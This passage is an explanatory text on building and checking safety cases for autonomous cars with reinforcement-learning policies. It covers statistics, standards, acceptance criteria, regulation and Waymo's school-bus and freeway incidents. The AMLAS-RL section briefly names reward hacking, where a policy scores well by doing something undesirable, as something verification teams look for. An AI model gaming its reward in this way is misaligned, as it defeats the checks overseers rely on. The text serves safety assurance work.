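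The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had missed. At one roundabout, the software stopped permanently if an entering vehicle was in a particular position. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, the software gave way to a car facing a red light because its predictions ignored traffic signals. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticize fixed scenarios because developers can tune a car to pass them, and random traffic makes this harder.

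Liu and colleagues also ran part of the licensing test on a real Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. Unlike the Lincoln in the 2023 study, the Tesla had to use its own sensors to detect the obstacles, which were a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases at about 20 mph. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of such situations, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

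## Building the safety case

A crash-rate estimate applies to one version of the software, in one set of conditions, under one model of traffic. Developers must explain in a safety case why the estimate should hold for the car they want to put on the road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a handbook from the University of York, ties each safety case to a specific application and operating environment.

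### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a *claim*, a statement that could turn out to be false. *Evidence* is a proof, a measurement or a test result. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the *assumptions* are statements the argument relies on without proof.

Suppose a developer claims that its car can stop within 30 m from 20 m/s. The evidence is 50 brake tests, in which the longest stopping distance was 27 m. The argument is that the test cars had the heaviest load and the most worn tyres allowed, so any other car of the same model would stop in a shorter distance. The developer assumes a dry road. If a reviewer finds that the test cars had new tyres, the 50 measurements are still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

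*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a UN regulation on automated lane keeping to explain how specific and general legal requirements enter the safety case differently. Engineers can check a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, by running a set of test cases and recording a pass or fail for each. No list of tests can prove compliance with a general requirement, such as the ban on causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so the manufacturer has to argue, with numbers, that its tests cover enough of what the car will encounter.

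### A case for a shielded lane-change policy

A safety case might cover an RL policy that decides when to change lanes, with a shield that blocks unsafe changes. Its top claim is that on dry motorways in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, the car's lane changes cause no more than three crashes per million hours. This limit and the failure rates below are illustrative. For comparison, RAND's rate for human drivers is 190 reported crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles, or about 85 per million hours at 20 m/s.

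The team begins by listing the hazards. The car could pull out in front of a faster vehicle, move into one alongside, or cut in too close behind one ahead. On a three-lane road, it could also enter the middle lane at the same moment as a car from the far side. A shield that checks only vehicles already in the target lane would miss that car. If the team leaves a hazard off the list, the shield won't be designed to prevent it.

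Crash records, fleet logs and deliberate searches for failures help fill the list. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that developers need enough confidence that unknown situations will not push the risk over the limit. One rough check is how often new kinds of hazard appear. If a fleet has met five kinds exactly once each in 10,000 hours, Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, gives a rate of about one new kind every 2,000 hours.

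The next part of the case is the envelope proof, and a reviewer should check that it matches the real manoeuvre. In the earlier example of Shi and colleagues' lane-change rule, a car travelling at 20 m/s needed a gap of 55 m to a vehicle approaching at 25 m/s, whose driver reacts within one second. Suppose the shield checks the gap when the car starts to move sideways, but the other driver notices only when the car crosses the line two seconds later. By then the gap is 45 m. If both vehicles have to brake to a stop at 4 m/s², the one behind hits the car at 8 m/s, even though the proof contains no error. The team can prevent this by adding 10 m to the required gap or by checking again at the line. The machine-checked RSS proof covers cars in a single lane, so the sideways movement needs a separate argument.

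The team also needs evidence that the assumptions hold. Suppose other drivers break them $10^{-4}$ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and 1% of these failures cause a crash. The proof then leaves

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6} \text{ crashes per hour,}$$

even if the shield never fails. About 30,000 hours without a broken assumption would support the first number at 95% confidence. Supporting the second takes about 300 broken assumptions without a crash, and a fleet that sees one every 10,000 hours would need three million hours to collect them. In practice the team would have to estimate the 1% in simulation, which makes the traffic model another assumption.

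The safety case needs evidence that the shield's code matches the proof, that the shield finishes each check in time, and that the policy cannot steer the car without going through it. Engineers can test the shield at the edge of the envelope, where it should block a lane change at a gap of 54.9 m and allow one at 55.1 m. They can also inject faults, for example by freezing a sensor reading, and record how the shield responds.

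Real shields have faults, so the safety case also needs results from testing the policy on held-out scenes with the shield switched off, reported together with the share of lane changes completed. If the shield were perfect, tests of the policy would matter only for comfort and progress.

### When the policy and the checker fail together

The remaining risk depends heavily on whether the policy and the shield's checking software fail in the same situations. Suppose the car needs to change lanes once an hour while another vehicle is in the way. The policy commands the lane change anyway with probability $10^{-3}$, and the checker wrongly approves an unsafe lane change with probability $10^{-3}$. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability $10^{-6}$.

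Now suppose that 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a camera that misses dark vehicles at dusk. Reliability engineers call this share $\beta$. With $p$ as the failure probability of each part,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2 = 10^{-4} + 0.81 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-4} .$$

If every joint failure causes a crash, the lane-change case has the following residual risk:

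| Cause | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|
| Other drivers break the envelope's assumptions | 1 |
| Policy and checker fail for separate reasons | 0.8 |
| Policy and checker fail for a shared reason | 100 |
| Total | About 102 |

The total is 34 times the limit in the top claim and higher than the human rate for all reported crashes. If the failures had been independent, the total would have been two per million hours, and the car would have met the limit. Making the checker's own code more reliable would barely help, because almost all the risk comes from the shared cause. Reducing the shared-cause risk to one crash per million hours requires $\beta$ to be 0.1%.

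Testing the policy and the checker separately cannot show whether their failures coincide, because each fails once in a thousand attempts either way. Engineers have to collect situations in which the policy fails and run the checker on those. If the checker catches all 300 failures in a sample, its miss rate in such situations is probably below 1%. That would limit joint failures to ten per million hours, still over three times the allowance for the whole safety case.

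Writing the two programs separately does not make them independent either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write 27 programs to the same specification and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people found the same parts of the problem hard. Two neural networks trained on similar recordings have at least as much in common as those programs, so a safety case needs stronger grounds for independence than separate code, such as a laser scanner that feeds only the checker.

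### What the standards require

Several standards set out what developers should include in a safety case, but none provides a test that proves a learned policy safe.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine which of four integrity levels applies. The strictest level sets a target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The standard suits the shield, which is conventional code on conventional hardware, better than the policy, which can make unsafe decisions without any fault. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the particular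 features of machine learning.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system that works as designed, for example when fog hides a vehicle or a passenger misuses a control in a foreseeable way. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. Developers have to set the acceptable rate of harm themselves. With a learned policy, they also have to repeat some of the sorting after each round of training, because a scenario that was harmless under the old weights may be hazardous under the new ones.

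The main requirement of UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety case. The standard is meant for vehicles without a human driver and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning. It also requires an independent assessment and continued tracking of *safety performance indicators*, measures that would show a claim starting to fail. It sets no maximum crash rate, so the assessor has to catch a weak argument about a policy.

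Good indicators are hard to find. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects papers from UN vehicle-regulation meetings, summarises a European Commission test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because crashes are so rare, an indicator this accurate would still flag mostly ordinary driving.

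ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the two ISO standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring, and calls for an assurance argument. Much of the data guidance suits networks trained on a fixed set of labelled images. But an RL policy produces its own data by acting, so developers have to apply the guidance to the simulator, the reward and the attackers that generate training cases.

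ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of whole automated vehicles, including those that need a person to take over on request. Developers still have to decide how to combine a mathematical proof about the shield with statistics about the policy.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. Its six stages cover scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The team writes part of the argument at each stage, and a failed check sends it back to an earlier one. The method was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL:

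1. *Scoping* stays the same. The team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet.
2. *Safety requirements* apply to sequences of actions, because a single action is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself.
3. *Data management* produces a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan, instead of data sets. The simulator has to be accurate and cover the operating environment.
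4. *Model learning* includes a log of design choices, above all the reward function.
5. *Verification* is the job of a separate team, and the developers do not see its plan in advance. It looks for dangerous situations and for *reward hacking*, where the policy scores well by doing something undesirable.
6. *Deployment* tests the policy inside the whole system and logs the sequence of states that led to each failure.

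The case study uses a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers trained it for 500 episodes and tested it in 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 more trials and analysed it with a model checker.

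| | Required | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements until the verification team started it near the obstacle, where it failed two. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The result supports their decision to withhold the verification plan from the developers, whose random trials had not exposed the weakness.

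Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% interval from about 57% to 65%, so it does not establish that the system meets the required 60%. The drop to 57.6% near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The longer time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence, but the team compared an average with a limit that applies to each mission. If half the missions spent five steps in unsafe zones and half spent 26, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would exceed the limit.

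There are also errors a reviewer should catch. The developers' collision rate is given as 7.56%, which is impossible with 1,000 trials. The formal requirements swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results follow the intended meaning, so the swap is probably only a printing error. In a real safety case, a shield built from a specification with the same mistake could pass every check of its code against that specification.

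### How safe is safe enough

A developer needs an acceptance criterion before it can finish the safety case. One option is a *positive risk balance*, which means being safer than human drivers overall. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this principle in 2017. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in the same year for allowing cars on the road once they are moderately better than the average driver. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain distance and an automated fleet would cause 70. If people keep driving themselves until a car is available that would cause only one death, 30 more people would die each time they drive that distance than if the fleet had replaced them.

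A total can hide who bears the risk. If the 100 deaths are 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and the fleet's 70 are 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians, the total falls while pedestrian deaths double. For this reason, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued that beating the average is not enough. He favours the criterion *absence of unreasonable risk*, which also covers risk shifted onto vulnerable people and crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* separates global limits on the whole fleet from limits on particular scenarios, and a scenario limit for pedestrians would reveal the increase in their deaths.

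Definitions of "unreasonable risk" vary. ISO 26262 defines it as risk that society's moral standards would not accept in the context. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A car can therefore avoid unreasonable risk under the EU definition with a positive risk balance, or with a risk equal to that of the manually driven vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN's lane-keeping regulation also uses human driving as its baseline but does not tie the comparison to the ODD.

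Newer UN rules require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who worsen the average. No crash statistics describe that driver, so manufacturers have to construct a model of one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft UN guidance, asks manufacturers to explain how they did this and does not presume that any one approach is better.

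A fixed rate, such as the one death per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend, is easier to check. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists other principles that ISO 21448 accepts for setting a target. One of them, *minimum endogenous mortality*, comes from European railway engineering and holds that a new technology should add little to a young person's existing risk of death. Engineers often set the limit at $10^{-5}$ a year. For someone who rides 500 hours a year, that allows one death per 50 million hours, 20 times the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend. Setting a fixed rate therefore takes as much judgement as making a comparison with people, though the judgement is easier to see.

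The most workable choice for a learned policy is probably to compare it with careful human driving in the same ODD and set separate limits for pedestrians and other groups. Developers can test this with injury data much sooner than any fleet could confirm the billion-hour target.

### Should developers write their own case?

Developers know the system best because they have the training logs, the failed versions and the reasons for each design choice. An outside author would have to get all of this from them. Writing the safety case also makes engineers state assumptions that would otherwise go unwritten. Their knowledge matters even more for large networks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has told the UN working group that end-to-end systems, where one network does everything from perception to decisions, offer limited insight into how they decide and make accidents hard to trace. An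 outsider who sees only the finished network would struggle to write anything useful about it.

The main objection is that an author who wants approval looks for supporting evidence. In the common-cause calculation, such an author can cut the estimated crash rate from 102 per million hours to about three by changing $\beta$ from 10% to 0.1%, and a reader who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether anyone measured $\beta$.

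The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet, and an adviser paid to check it did not stop it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work had missed the key dangers and suffered from a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Leveson has since argued that engineers should look for evidence that a system is unsafe, because arguing that it is safe invites confirmation bias.

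Independent review can help if the reviewers have the time and access to do more than read the document. They should be able to run the policy on their own scenarios, as the York verification team did, and choose their own value of $\beta$. The developer should also state in advance what would defeat each claim. In the lane-change case, two broken assumptions in the first 1,000 hours would be a clear warning, because only 0.1 would be expected at the claimed rate. Developers should still write the case, but someone else should decide whether it is good enough.

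### Where the law requires a safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that both require a documented safety case and an audited *safety management system*, the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to manage risk. Neither relies on a fixed performance score. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair said that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

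The rules have different legal force. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. As of late 2026 the regulation is still formally a draft. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of parties as 62, so it would take 13 objections to block adoption. A UN official told AFP that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027. A country can also decline to apply it.

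Global Technical Regulation 26, the version for the United States, Canada and China, does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists "submission of a valid Safety Case" among its provisions. Each party should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and a party that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

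In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated parking. Since September 2022, manufacturers have had to submit their acceptance criteria, their safety concept, their choice of normal, critical and failure scenarios, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Together these amount to a safety case, which authorities assess before they approve the vehicle.

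Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of careful and competent human drivers and leaves the detailed conditions for authorisation to later regulations. The Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case. Britain is also a party to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 matters there too.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires a safety case. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, with comments due by July 2027. On 30 July the agency also allowed Zoox to sell rides in cars that do not meet eight federal standards, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes. Those standards cover equipment such as wipers, mirrors, lamps and brakes,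 not driving decisions, but the agency can add operating conditions to the exemption later. States can require their own permits. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a July letter in which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems. Such a system shows how a company handles risk, but it does not by itself contain an argument that a particular car is safe.

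Rules on software updates will matter most for learned policies. According to Mondaq, the UN framework prohibits self-modifying AI, which would rule out a policy that keeps learning while it carries passengers. Developers could still retrain the policy elsewhere and install the new version. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI instead of approving each model update. That would save much repeated work, but a well-run company can still train a worse policy, so each update would still need new policy tests and a new estimate of shared failures.

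## Testing the safety case against deployed fleets

Once a car carries passengers, its operator can compare the claims in the safety case with what happens on the road. A fault in how a large fleet handles a common traffic rule may show up every week, while a change in the death rate could take years to detect.

### What to watch after release

| Event | What it can reveal | Result that should reopen the safety case |
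|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Whether the car meets its main claim | A rate above the claimed limit, or one serious crash of a kind the case ruled out |
| Near misses | Changes in driving that crashes are too rare to show | A lasting rise after an update, or a cluster in one kind of place |
| Shield interventions | How much the car relies on its checks | A rise in their rate or size, or a crash after the shield approved the policy's actions |
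| Broken assumptions | Whether the envelope proof applies to real traffic | More than the case allows for |
| Rule violations | Dangerous driving that happened to end without a crash | Repeated violations with one cause, or any repeat after a fix |

These triggers are suggestions, and operators should set their own before release, so that a bad result can't influence the choice. If a fleet logs 100 near misses a week, chance gives a standard deviation of about 10, so a count of 110 in the week after an update is within normal variation, but 140 should be investigated. A minor crash doesn't require reopening the safety case if its cause is familiar and the crash rate stays within the claimed rate. When a trigger is met, engineers re-examine the claim that failed, and the operator can remove the affected roads or hours from the ODD in the meantime.

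All of these counts should be compared with miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes in California's 2026 records up to 19 November. Without mileage, that figure can't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than other companies' cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling.

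### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash counts and mileage. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

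The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

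The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but the benchmark is also uncertain. For example, without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often someone else ran into the back of a Waymo.

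The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Again treating the human rate as exact gives an interval of about 60% to 76% for that reduction.

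The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the Waymo rate was 4% higher, but that estimate is based on few miles. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the estimated reduction depends on the outcome chosen.

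### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' view that the result may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than cars overall and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which largely answers the objection about old cars. The objection about distracted drivers remains, and Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

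Some Waymo cars are empty between rides, so they have fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

Crash severity also depends on the type of road, because crashes at lower speeds are less severe. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Jacobs also reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This doesn't necessarily mean Waymo drives poorly at night, because the share can be higher even when the rate of crashes in the dark is lower. For example, if human drivers had 100 crashes, 25 in the dark, and Waymo had 32 over the same distance, 12 in the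 dark, Waymo's share would be 38% compared with 25% for human drivers, even though it had about half as many crashes in the dark.

Infobae also reports Koopman's objection that company-wide averages can serve as publicity and understate rare failures and traffic jams. The school-bus and work-zone cases below support him, since most of those events ended without a collision and so didn't count toward the crash rate.

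These comparisons measure the combined effect of Waymo's sensors, maps, driving software, checking layer, remote assistants and choice of streets, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning (RL). To do that, engineers would have to compare two versions that differ only in their RL training. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles at Waymo's current crash rate. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that rate the experiment would take about five years.

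### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

By the $3/n$ rule, 271 million miles is about enough to show a death rate no higher than the 2025 US rate, but only if nobody died. The US rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and rural roads.

Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. The 95% reduction in the combined category makes a lower death rate plausible. But a fleet could have a low combined count and still kill an unusually large share of the people it hurt.

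The company also cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused those crashes, the study can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of its own.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo going around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations in the first three months of its school year. A student was still in the road during one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's public schools knew of six violations.

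*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the cause from Waymo's recall filing. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo adds that the car could still detect and avoid pedestrians. The decision was illegal and dangerous even though no component had failed. A monitor that checked the car's behavior against the school-bus rule, written as a formula, would have flagged the car as soon as it moved, provided the monitor read the bus's lights correctly.

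Waymo installed new software by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students got on and off buses until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and by 1 December had received its 20th citation in Austin.

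Two weeks was too short to judge the fix. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) puts the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two weeks would average three violations, with a 20% chance of one or none. Those two weeks also included Thanksgiving, so there were fewer school days. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

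On 12 January 2026, another Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

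The assistant's wrong answer caused a violation that better driving software might not have prevented. If a fleet asks assistants 100 times a week whether a bus's lights are on, and 1% of the answers are wrong, it could pass a bus illegally every week. The safety case therefore needs a measured error rate for the assistants. Engineers can also program the car to wait after a "Yes" and to proceed after a "No" only if its own cameras also detect that the lights are off. The car would then wait longer at some buses.

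Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so "better than human drivers" is a weak target for this rule. A fleet could meet that target and still pass buses regularly. The acceptance criterion should be a limit on violations per stopped bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

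That reply deserves some weight, because Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and the old rate would have produced about 30 citations in that time. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness records it and someone follows it up, so the citation count is reliable only if the district kept monitoring as closely as before. The reply also doesn't explain why the violations continued after November 2025, which NHTSA is trying to establish.

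### A child hidden by queued cars

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, five vehicles were queuing at a junction when the child got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right hit her. She reported minor injuries.

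The following parameters are illustrative and don't come from the investigation. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) needs

$$7.6 \times 0.5 + \frac{7.6^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 3.8 + 3.6 = 7.4 \text{ m}$$

to stop. Waymo says that its car had slowed to about 6 mph at impact, as Hawkins reports for *The Verge*. With these parameters, that speed would mean the car began to respond about 7.0 m from the child and was half a metre short of stopping. At 15 mph it would have needed only 6.2 m.

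Whether the car should have been going slower depends on what it assumes about people it can't see. Suppose a hidden pedestrian has to cover a sideways distance $s$ at speed $u$ to reach the car's path. If the car is far enough away, it can stop. If it is very close, its front has already passed by the time the pedestrian arrives. One of the two always works if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in the time $s/u$:

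$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{16} \le \frac{v s}{u} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le 16\left(\frac{s}{u} - 0.5\right).$$

With 1.5 m between the queue and the car's path, and a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s, the car's limit is 4 m/s, or 9 mph. If the pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, the limit is zero. Another metre of space to the side raises the limit for the running pedestrian to 5.3 m/s, or 12 mph. Even then, the pedestrian could run into the side of the car.

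A child running out between cars is foreseeable near a school at drop-off time, so the collision should prompt a review of the part of the safety case that sets speeds and side clearances past queued cars, even if investigators find that the car responded as designed. Allowing for a running child beside every parked car would make many streets impassable, but changing the assumption only for school zones and school hours would limit the added journey time.

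### Closed freeway lanes

Starting in early April 2026, Waymo cars in California and Arizona drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* confirms the recall. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July.

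On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

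Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept testing with people behind the wheel. The company said the work-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will lift the ban only once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

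The crash record could not have shown this problem, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, as the company has few freeway miles, and the incidents would not have counted as crashes anyway. A safety envelope could miss it too, since a car can keep every RSS distance while driving down a closed lane. The failed assumption was that the car would recognize and avoid closures.

The three cars near Burlingame also show how failures can cluster. The $3/n$ rule treats each mile as an independent risk, but cars that share software and maps can all make the same mistake at the same closure. Engineers should treat those three entries as one failure, even though each could have hurt someone. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), some of the earlier closures had been planned. Road agencies' schedules could therefore give the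 car a second source of information that doesn't depend on reading a sign.

### Retesting a software update

Waymo says it tests every new release against set criteria before using it, but its crash comparison pools all releases. At nearly four million miles a week, an update that doubled the injury-crash rate would cause about five such crashes in its first week instead of three. The overall reduction would still round to 82%. Operators therefore need tests aimed at the update itself. For the school-bus fix, they could proceed as follows:

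1. Engineers replay every recorded violation in simulation with the old software. If the old version stays stopped, the simulator isn't reproducing the fault, and a pass by the new version proves nothing.
2. They run the new version on those cases and on many variations, with different lighting, distances, road layouts and traffic behind the car. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 varied stops without a violation would support a failure rate below 1%. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could still pass ten of them illegally at that rate. Supporting a limit of one violation in a 36-week school year would take about 108,000 clean stops.
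3. They test what the fix might have broken. The fault came from a feature meant to keep priority vehicles moving, so a more patient car might now block an ambulance. They also rerun the permanent set of past failures and the ordinary driving tests.
4. They test the remote assistants with the same scenes, including unclear images and time pressure.
5. The operator releases the update to a few cars, with trained drivers on board during school hours, and counts violations per stopped bus. It decides beforehand what result will end the trial.

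The trial needs to be longer to support a stronger claim. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two normal school weeks without one would be good evidence of an improvement. Showing a 90% reduction would take about 20 such weeks.

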